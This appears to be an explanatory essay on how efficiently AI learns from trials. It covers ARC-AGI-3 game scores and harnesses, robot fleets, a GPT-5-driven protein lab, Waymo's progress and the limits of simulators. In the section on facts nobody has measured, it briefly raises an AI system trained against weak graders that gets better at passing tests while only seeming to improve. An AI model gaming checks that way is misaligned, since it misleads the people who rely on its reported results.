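A search needs fewer trials if the searcher learns more from each one. People seem to learn much more from a little experience than AI systems do, but the size of this gap depends on how it is measured. Training a model takes vastly more data than a child ever receives in words. Once trained, however, the best models can now work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person, without any change to their weights.

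### The data needed for training

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or 50,000 to more than a million times as much.

Driving shows a similar gap. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Patel argues that even if the 16 years of life before that count as training data, the total is at least a thousand times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

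Patel also argues that models still learn slowly after training on internet text. For each new skill, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts it hundreds or thousands of times. The number varies, though, and the Tencent model described earlier reached its target after an average of about 25 attempts per problem.

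Bigger models learn more from the same data, so greater size might seem to be the answer. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. But *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its data, suggest that extra size would close little of the gap. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

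L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The researchers fitted the other constants to training runs and found α to be about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

When a company divides its computing power optimally between weights and data, the size term, A/N^α, is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term, B/D^β. Unlimited weights would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. Growing a model from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion, to match the brain, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

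These figures assume that computing power is divided optimally between model size and training data. Companies often train a model on more data than the formula recommends for its size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the recommended amount, unlimited weights could cut the data needed by a factor of about 30. That would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 1,700-fold.

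The formula describes one family of networks, trained in one way and on each text about once. It implies a limit on what size alone can achieve, but better training methods could achieve more. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

### What people already know

Much of the disagreement is about what a person brings to a new task. A teenager who spends 20 hours learning to drive has already spent many years seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of that as well as how to drive.

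In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on prior knowledge in a simple platform game. They turned recognisable objects into plain blocks, disguised the ladders and ledges, and made things with the same function look different. When the main visual clues were all hidden at once, players explored almost at random and took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that normally took under two. In a smaller game, a learning program that sought out surprises mostly did as well without these clues as with them, because it had never used them.

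Prior knowledge explains much of humans' learning efficiency, but not all of it. Nobody has an algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years reading, watching videos and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, self-driving companies would have had strong reason to use it, though the resulting model might be too large for a car's computer.

A count of words also leaves out most of what people take in. Patel elsewhere counts an hour of video as a million tokens, and at that rate 18 years of waking life would come to about 100 billion tokens. This would shrink the gap to a factor of between a hundred and a few thousand. Other estimates suggest that people take in as much sensory data as the largest models are trained on. The estimates differ because they depend on how finely one divides up an image.

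But blind people are not much less intelligent than sighted people, so all those images can't be what makes people intelligent. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, similarly notes that deaf and blind people often do worse on language tasks but have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

Another common reply is that evolution trained the brain in advance. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is too small to store that much learned detail, but evolution may have shaped how the brain learns and what it tries to get better at. If so, people have a better learning method, which AI researchers might also be able to find.

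People also choose much of their own experience. A child can ask about the thing that puzzles it, while a model in its first stage of training reads whatever comes next. Well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, as with the potter who found a cracking temperature in ten firings instead of 1,023. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that choosing experience could in theory account for the whole gap but probably doesn't, because the things children choose to explore don't look especially informative.

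The point about prior knowledge matters most for exploration because a company that wants to use AI for discovery will start with a trained model, not random weights. The relevant comparison is therefore with an educated adult facing the same new problem. Patel believes the model would still learn less from each trial, since an experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, but the essay offers no measurement of this. The results of Agashe and colleagues on the language Q fit Patel's view, since their model still failed most of the test problems after training with solved examples. But they tested learning through changes to the weights, and a model can also learn without changing them.

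Patel thinks slow training hardly matters for common kinds of work, because a company can afford to teach a skill very inefficiently if it does so once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This reasoning doesn't extend to skills that nobody has, because no company can buy examples of them.

### Games without instructions

*In-context learning* is learning from what the model has seen in the current session, without any change to its weights. For example, a model might read the manual for a new tool and then use the tool correctly, or it might press an unmarked button, see a door open, and later press the button again to get through.

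*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures this second kind of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio to make the benchmark's 135 original games, of which 25 are public and 110 are private. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win.

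The games rely on ideas that people pick up early in life, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity, and creatures that pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The first level of each game is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To rule out brute force, the designers checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first. They also tried to make every game unlike the others, and treated two games as probably too similar if one short program could solve both.

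The benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. If an AI system finishes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h actions, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 percent. In practice, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a typical human. Agents can earn a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline, which makes up for slower levels in the same game. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completes three of five levels can score at most 40 percent for that game.

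Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The score therefore combines two of the factors that Sourbut separates: how much a learner learns from each result and how well it chooses what to try next. Within a single playthrough, each move may depend on what the last one revealed, so running extra copies of a model does little to speed up this part of the search, but halving the number of moves it needs does shorten it.

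The human baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two finished it. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all of the games means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

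### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, machines that adapt efficiently enough to make major innovations were still well out of reach. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

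GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize reported its results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and the game. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only what the model writes in its notes, and 99.9 percent with one that also preserved its private reasoning.

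| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of model performance, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results that the foundation released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, which carried its own notes from move to move more successfully than any rival, had the best standard score.

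In a run with reasoning preserved, Astra scored 98.6 percent and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, averaging about half as many per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, since a model might need far more exploration than a person even when it could finish a game. It found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, though brute-force methods still waste many moves.

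Smaller models have not caught up. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of fixed visual puzzles, but only 2.6 percent on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent on the puzzles and 72.4 percent on the games. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap on the games. Still, a model can evidently be good at finding a pattern in examples without being good at collecting those examples itself.

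### Why memory mattered so much

OpenAI investigated the harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play simple puzzles, even though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI found that two features of ARC Prize's set-up caused much of the model's low score.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and its short comments on them, but not the thinking behind them. For example, if it worked out over several moves that a blue tile rotates a wall but did not write this in its visible reply, it had to work it out again before the next move.

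The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 grids. One public game has a level that takes people about 50 moves. If a model played that level, the record of its first experiments would be deleted before it finished, and it might have to repeat them.

OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with *compaction*, in which the system summarises the conversation when it grows too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI noted that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness had put them in unfamiliar conditions.

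ARC Prize defended its approach as fair, The Decoder reported, because it wanted a single set-up without special settings for each company. It also believes that a truly general system should manage with notes it writes for itself, and the standard harness gives a model everything it needs to do so. Both arguments are reasonable, because the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness measures how well a model decides what is worth remembering, while the other measures how well it performs with the better memory settings that a customer will usually have. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

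Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning, Astra's score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. When that reasoning was preserved, extra effort hardly helped, and every setting scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, including the one with no extra reasoning.

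In general, a learner gains much less from a trial if it forgets what it concluded. Potters who recorded every firing, but not why they chose it or what they concluded from the cracks, would waste many firings for the same reason.

### How a model explores a game

Astra's notes show part of how it learned with so few moves. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording the position of each object, the rules it had inferred and the moves it still planned to make. One note for a game with sliding mechanisms listed which parts to lengthen or shorten, in order, and the coordinates of the controls.

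When ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code, the model built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs can't be compared with the human baseline.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had built a whole harness around this idea by July. Their system, Schema, leads a model through a cycle much like a physicist's:

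1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes those objects.
3. It runs the program against the record of past moves and corrects any rule that fails.
4. It plans a route to the goal inside the program, then tries the plan in the game.

In this setting, extra thinking is worthwhile if it saves moves. The model can reject a wrong rule without making another move if the rule contradicts something that happened earlier, even twenty moves before. Planning inside the program also uses no moves. With this harness, a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99 percent on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent. Zeng and colleagues did not change the models' weights, but they ran each game with a weaker model or setting first, retried any game that scored below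 80, and kept the better result. These scores therefore overstate performance on a first attempt.

Earlier harnesses had not generalised well. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other games. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. Developers can easily build their own understanding of the games they have seen into a harness.

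*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that used a cheaper model in the 2026 competition on the same benchmark. The agent ran on a single graphics card without internet access. It made a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules, then recorded what it had confirmed and ruled out in files that remained when the context window filled up. Its developers did not train it on the test games or give it a learned strategy for exploring. It scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. The winner on the private games, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6 percent, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

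### Practice before the test

A model that learns a new game in a few dozen moves may have needed an enormous amount of training to gain that ability. The low action counts show that slow learning during training can produce fast learning afterwards, so they don't refute Patel's comparison.

Some of that training may have been close to the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of this in the foundation's earlier puzzles. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, referring to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. A company could likewise generate thousands of small games and train a model to explore them.

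The designers made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes this harder to exploit. Practice on many invented games could still teach a model good general habits, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. Such habits would be useful in many other settings, but these scores don't measure how far they extend beyond small grid puzzles.

### Short games with an undo key

The games are also unusually easy to explore. Most take a person a few minutes, and the designers aimed for no more than about 20. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one clear observation can settle a question, whereas a potter might need dozens of firings. A player can restart a failed level, and some games let the player undo a move. Every level has a definite end, and the player can see when they have reached it. ARC Prize itself points out that the benchmark does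 not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

A system that needs few moves can still need a lot of money or computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a human tester attempted. Using more computation to save moves makes sense when each trial is slow or expensive. In a game that runs at a thousand frames a second, a company might do better to let a simpler program try millions of moves.

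Each game has a hidden goal that somebody designed, but part of research is deciding which goals are worth pursuing. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, and it calls AI systems' weakness at this the "invention gap". It thinks the skills that solved the games also produced the year's mathematical proofs, which likewise began from problems that people had already stated precisely.

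Nothing Astra learns in a game enters its weights, so another copy playing the same game has to discover the rules for itself unless it receives Astra's notes. A page of notes can explain the rules of a puzzle, but it can hardly teach a skill such as judging from the colour of a flame when to stop heating a kiln.

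## Trials in the physical and social world, and simulated substitutes

Trials are harder to repeat in the physical and social world than in software. An AI system that gets stuck in a puzzle game can restart the level, but a robot that spills tea has to wait until somebody wipes the table, and a company can't go back to the day before it launched a bad product. Running more copies of a model also helps less outside a computer, because each copy needs its own robot, laboratory or customers to try anything.

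| Trial | Time per trial | Can it be reset? | How many at once | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a program | At most 77 minutes on average | Yes, automatically | 11,858 | Computing time |
| Packing a phone box with a robot | 2–3 minutes | Yes, by hand | 96 | An operator's time |
| Making a protein in a small well | Usually 20 hours | Yes, with fresh ingredients | 312 per plate, up to 146 plates in a round | About 3 cents of ingredients |
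| Driving with nobody at the wheel | Minutes for a ride, years to compare serious crashes | No | More than 3,600 cars | Possible injury or death |
| Testing a drug on patients | Months, or decades for ageing | No | One per volunteer | Possible harm to a patient |
| Running a business | Months or years | No | As many as money and customers allow | The money invested |

For software, two-week totals from Amazon's training system imply that the average sandbox stayed open for at most 77 minutes. For drugs, Transformer gives the extreme case of researchers who might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. For businesses, Dwarkesh Patel puts the wait at months or years. One of his examples is giving an AI system $100 million in 2002 to build SpaceX, so a single failed trial could cost that much.

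At these speeds, twenty rounds of search would take about a day for software, 17 days for proteins, and 1,200 years for a drug whose effects take 60 years to appear.

### Robots that pool their experience

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised packing a phone box. Each robot had to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone in their places and close the lid, which took two to three minutes. Their attempts were used to improve one shared model, which had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections and succeeded 79.2 percent of the time before this practice began. During the practice, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and put everything back for the next one.

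Each robot practised for the same length of time, whatever the fleet size. With 96 robots, the success rate rose to 98.3 percent. With 16 it reached 86.7 percent, and with eight the model got worse, perhaps because eight robots collected too few successes to cover the many ways of failing. The tests used two robots that had taken no part in the training and only 120 attempts for each version of the model, so the gain with 16 robots could be due to chance, but the gain with 96 is too large for that.

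A larger fleet also made more attempts in total, so the results don't show whether 16 robots practising six times as long would have done as well as 96. More robots may still be better, because even robots of the same make differ slightly. Earlier in the project, learning from a single robot sometimes made the model worse, possibly because it adapted too closely to that robot and its operator.

How the model learned from failures mattered even more than the number of robots. When an attempt failed, the training program took about three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end. It searched the whole fleet's successful recordings for the ten most similar stretches, then trained the model more often on what the robots had done there. So a robot that dropped a charger could learn from another that had placed it correctly from nearly the same position. Without this search,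 16 robots reached only 64.2 percent, well below where they had started. The search added 22.5 percentage points, while going from 16 robots to 96 added 11.6.

Physical machines also break down. In the fleet of 96 robots, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. Faults took up 1.3 percent of robot time, or about 27 minutes of one robot's time per fault. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for that long, the robots would have spent more time waiting than working. The control software avoided this by restarting each faulty robot while the rest kept working.

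Even so, 96 robots make attempts much more slowly than software can. At two minutes per attempt, they could pack at most 2,880 boxes an hour. The language model at Tencent made 122,880 attempts at mathematics problems in about nine hours. The robots would need at least 43 hours to make that many attempts, and a single robot would need almost six months, with people resetting the table after every attempt.

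Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, got a useful improvement from far fewer attempts. They trained one model on 16 robots for four hours, which gave about 60 hours of recorded work on eight tasks. Twelve robots worked on four long tasks, with three robots each on brewing tea, mixing cocktails, making fruit juice and packing shoes. The other four restocked grocery shelves. Making tea took three to five minutes, so those three robots could have tried it at most 240 times. The average score on the long tasks, which included partial credit for each completed step, rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

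A few hundred attempts were enough because the model could already do most of the task. It had been trained on demonstrations and on recordings of earlier successes and failures, and people could take over when a robot ran into difficulty. In both projects, the robots were improving a skill they already had. A robot that had never managed to close the phone box would have had no successful recordings to search.

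### A laboratory with GPT-5 choosing the experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, look for cheaper recipes for *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Nobody knew beforehand what those recipes would be. A recipe includes DNA, cell extract, salts, energy sources and many other ingredients, and changing one can alter how the others work.

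Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the cycle:

1. GPT-5 designs plates of 78 recipes, each of which the laboratory will make four times.
2. A program rejects designs that the machines could not carry out.
3. The machines mix the ingredients, keep them warm for about 20 hours, and measure how brightly the resulting protein glows.
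4. GPT-5 reads the measurements, writes notes on what it thinks they mean, and designs the next round.

In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 of these recipes on 480 plates. Extra plates brought the total to about 36,000. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre. Failures cost little because each reaction was only 20 millionths of a litre, which took about three cents of ingredients at the old recipe's price.

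Testing the recipes one at a time would have taken 67 years. Running each round in parallel reduced the minimum to six periods of 20 hours, or five days, but the project took about 180 days. The plates did not all run at once, and when the laboratory was busy some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. People also prepared and loaded the ingredients, bought new ones that GPT-5 had asked for, and worked out by hand why some liquids were not being dispensed accurately. More copies of GPT-5 would not have made deliveries arrive sooner. The last three rounds took only two months, so the work around the experiments could be sped up.

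In the first round of that work, four reactions that were meant to be identical often differed from one another by more than 40 percent. Changes to the stock solutions reduced the typical variation to 17 percent, so GPT-5 could detect smaller differences between recipes from the same number of reactions.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after GPT-5 had gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5 set a new record within three rounds of getting these resources. But Ginkgo's staff had also switched to different DNA and improved the cell extract before the fourth round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of better materials. GPT-5 did show useful knowledge of its own by suggesting several of the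 low-cost ingredients behind the earlier record before it saw the paper.

The search was for recipes to make one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows. When Smith and colleagues used one of the new recipes to make twelve other proteins, six came out in amounts large enough to see in a standard laboratory test. Each of the other six might need its own search.

### Why self-driving took so long

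A ruined protein reaction harms nobody, so Ginkgo could run thousands from the first day. Self-driving cars can fail dangerously, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares their development with AlphaZero's. Both improved in a loop. As the cars got better, they could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving them further. AlphaZero, whose mistakes were harmless, went through its loop in hours, while the cars took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much larger each cycle of driving could be than the one before.

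Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. It grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet in each city, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars.

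Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026, the total for five cities was 271 million miles, according to Waymo. The cars had driven further in those nine months than in all the years before. Safety therefore slowed the work mainly while the system still drove poorly. Once it drove well enough, Waymo could add cars at the pace of an ordinary growing business.

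As self-driving cars become safer, serious failures become too rare to learn from. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about three such crashes in total, or one every 90 million miles. At Waymo's stated pace of four million miles a week, one would occur about every five months. Comparing two versions of the software by waiting for ten serious crashes with each would take the whole fleet almost nine years.

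Engineers therefore need signs of bad driving that appear long before a crash. An AI system that Waymo calls the Critic reviews recorded drives and flags illegal, unsafe or uncomfortable behaviour, such as rough braking. This is a form of partial credit, and it has the usual weakness that smoother braking might not mean fewer deaths.

When thousands of cars run the same software, they share its faults. Semafor reports that Waymo once recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Human drivers' bad habits differ from person to person, and most drivers would recognize a chain across a driveway.

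The comparison with AlphaZero probably blames safety too much for Waymo's slow progress. Waymo started before modern deep learning, so for years it could not have built today's system however many risks it took. Rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are now betting that a single network that turns camera images directly into steering can get there faster. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai replies that AI in the physical world has no reload button to undo its mistakes. Waymo has an obvious interest in this view, since its head start is worth most if no rival can skip the miles of real-world driving.

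Caution can also cause harm. Semafor cites a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which estimated that hundreds of thousands fewer people could die over three decades if companies released self-driving cars as soon as they drove a little more safely than people, instead of waiting until the cars were much safer. The speed of real-world trials depends partly on which risks a society will accept, and people tend to judge a death caused by an experiment more harshly than one an experiment might have prevented. For drug tests and economic policy, Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse any rapid increase in experiments for the sake of AI development, and they think societies should refuse.

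### Simulators that people build

A simulator replaces a real trial with a calculated one. An AI system can replay the task without hurting anyone, and copies of it can practise as fast as the computers allow. Chess is ideal for this because a program can apply the rules exactly. To simulate a street, designers have to decide how tyres grip, what the sensors pick up and how other people behave.

The simplest method is to replay a recording, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the other cars in a recording can't react to what the Waymo car does now. If it brakes earlier than it did originally, the car behind may drive straight through it. Waymo therefore uses simulated traffic that reacts. When a car cuts across three lanes of a motorway, the system can try braking, swerving or holding its course, and see how the other drivers respond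 in each case. It can also repeat an event that a real car might meet once in a million trips.

Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, at least 50 for every driverless mile on the road. It still concludes that driverless miles have no substitute, because real streets produce situations that a simulation oversimplifies. Its safety record is good evidence that skills practised partly in simulation can work on real roads, but it can't measure how much the simulated miles contributed, because the system also learned from real ones. The record also comes from city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance, which analysts raised as a limit, according to Quartz (2026).

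Building a simulator by hand is slow. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI models, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that his company relies on expert attackers to build environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and that there are a limited number of good ones to hire. Replicas of ordinary software are easier to build, since a coding model can copy what a program does. But a replica of an email program doesn't reproduce how colleagues respond to the emails, including when they misread them.

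### Simulators that a system learns

A system can also learn a simulator from its own experience. This simulator, called a *world model*, is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The system uses it to try out many actions, then carries out the most promising one in reality. The result shows whether the prediction was right.

EfficientZero, a game-playing program from 2021, supplemented two hours of real play on each Atari video game with simulated play. AlphaZero had known the rules of chess from the start, but EfficientZero had to learn how each game behaved by playing it. For every step in the real game, it played through dozens of possibilities in its own model. Two hours contain roughly 100,000 decisions, so 50 simulated continuations for each would come to five million. Patel says EfficientZero would probably beat a person who was new to the game and had the same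 two hours.

EfficientZero played no more real games than a person, but it practiced far more if imagined games count, so whether it learned faster depends on whether one includes them. When a real trial takes a day in a kiln, only the number of real trials matters much, because a computer can run the imagined ones overnight.

Small errors limit how far ahead a learned model can predict. Suppose it predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils what follows. It will get ten steps in a row right about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred only about 37 percent of the time. Short simulated sequences are therefore much more reliable than long ones, and a system can keep errors from building up by acting, observing the result and planning again.

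Patel suggests a similar method, called "dreaming", for language models at work. After a session with a customer, a model would write practice environments resembling that session, try different approaches in them, and train on those that worked. The customer would need to take part in only one session. Patel calls the idea much more speculative than the others, since a workplace is harder to simulate than a game. The model could also learn bad habits, such as wasting people's time if its simulated customers were more patient than real ones.

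### Facts that nobody has measured

A simulator can calculate the consequences of what its builders know, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Suppose the potters' local ash contains a mineral that makes glazes crack, and no one has tested for it. A simulator that was perfect in every other respect could still be wrong about whether a glaze will crack. More copies running the same simulator would all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement might look like confirmation.

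Reed argues that automated researchers would face this problem in most fields, because they could not tell whether they were really improving. One of Reed's examples comes from coding, where grading is relatively easy. Software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Reed thinks an AI system that practised only against such graders would get better at passing tests while seeming to get better at everything.

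The usual reply is that a simulator can be imperfect if somebody checks it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer that AI could learn mostly in digital environments. He thinks a small sample of human-made tasks might be enough to confirm that its way of learning works more widely.

A rough simulator can be valuable even if most of the candidates it selects fail in real trials. Suppose ten out of 10,000 possible glazes would survive firing. A simulator correctly predicts that nine of those ten will survive, but wrongly predicts the same for 5 percent of the bad ones. Testing only the glazes it selects would take about 509 kiln firings instead of 10,000 and would still find nine of the ten good glazes.

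The check can also correct a biased simulator. Suppose the potters want to know how often a certain kind of pot survives. They fire a few real pots, simulate the same ones, and then simulate a huge number of others. Their best estimate is

real average + b × (average of all simulations − average of the simulations that match the real pots)

where b is a weight that they choose to make the estimate as accurate as possible. If the correlation between simulated and real results is ρ, the number of real firings needed for a given accuracy falls to 1 − ρ² of what it would otherwise be. Statisticians call this a control variate.

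| Correlation with reality | Real firings needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no simulator) | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

The savings from a simulator grow with its quality, from small for a mediocre one to large for an excellent one. Even a useless simulator does hardly any harm, because the real firings correct the estimate.

The protein laboratory also used a cheap substitute, running its trials in small plates instead of the test tubes used for the earlier record. Less oxygen reaches the liquid in a plate, so results can differ between the two. Of the six recipes that Smith and colleagues list as their best, the one with the lowest yield in the smallest wells (0.29 grams per litre) tied for the highest in tubes (3.04). The one with the highest yield in the wells (0.78) came second to last in tubes. Six selected recipes are too few to show how well the plates predict in general,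 and the measurements in the wells varied a lot. But choosing only the recipe with the highest yield in the plates would have missed the cheapest one, which Smith and colleagues found because they retested a varied selection of good recipes in tubes.

Checking with real trials works much less well when the simulator rejects what the searcher is looking for. If the missing mineral made the simulator reject all ten good glazes, every firing it recommended would fail. The potters could fire some rejected glazes at random, but with ten good ones among 10,000, a hundred firings would find one only about 10 percent of the time. A few real trials can measure how accurate a simulator is on ordinary cases, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare exception that a new capability may depend on. Waymo's real miles are valuable because they keep turning up events that nobody thought to simulate.

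### Customers and rivals

Reed's second objection, described as more fundamental and more speculative, is that even an unlimited computer could not simulate a market, because the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Unlike a mineral in the ash, which is there whether or not anyone measures it, people's opinions of a new product don't exist until the product does, and a rival's response depends on what the rival knows and wants at the time. Reed traces the point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge that no central planner could collect.

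Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed spends weeks planning every round, but says the plan no longer fits the game at all after about five minutes because the other players don't act as planned. Reed sees this as another reason AI has to be deployed before it can become capable in most fields.

Practice against simulated opponents can still be useful, even though the example shows that plans fail against real ones. AlphaZero beat Stockfish without ever meeting it in training, because playing against itself had prepared it for a huge range of replies. In business, unlike chess, the possible moves are not fixed and no rules specify what a customer wants. Practice with varied simulated customers might still teach a system to notice quickly what a real one wants, so that it would need fewer real trials, though it would still need some.

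*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a published conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. Narayanan says that really convincing simulations would count against the idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI development, as would skills that carried over from games to open-ended work. Cotra worries that companies might develop a general and flexible system almost entirely in this way, and that people outside would have little warning of it.

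Narayanan also doubts that running a company successfully is a fixed skill that a system could acquire. Success means having an edge over competitors, so if everyone can use the same AI system, it gives nobody an edge. Cotra replies that a company without the system would still lose to companies that had it. Both can be right, because a thousand copies that practised against one another would all become better managers, but most would still fail when they competed for the same customers.

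Some trials with real customers are fast. A shop with a million online visitors can show a thousand versions of a page to different people on the same afternoon. Cursor's editing tool learns from its users in roughly this way. So Reed may be right that a system has to be in use before it can learn what people want, but the learning itself can take only days. This works for small decisions with quick results, such as whether somebody clicks or accepts an edit. It does not work for a decision that a company can make only once. The shop can test a thousand prices on different groups of visitors, but it can't launch a thousand versions of its whole business in the same market to see which one a rival fails to copy.

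## Exploration inside automated AI research

AI research suits automated exploration much better than business does. A researcher with an idea for improving training can change the training program, train a small model with it and measure the result. A computer can grade and repeat the trial without involving customers or rivals. AI systems that could do all of this work would be searching for ways to improve themselves, including ways to learn from fewer trials in other fields.

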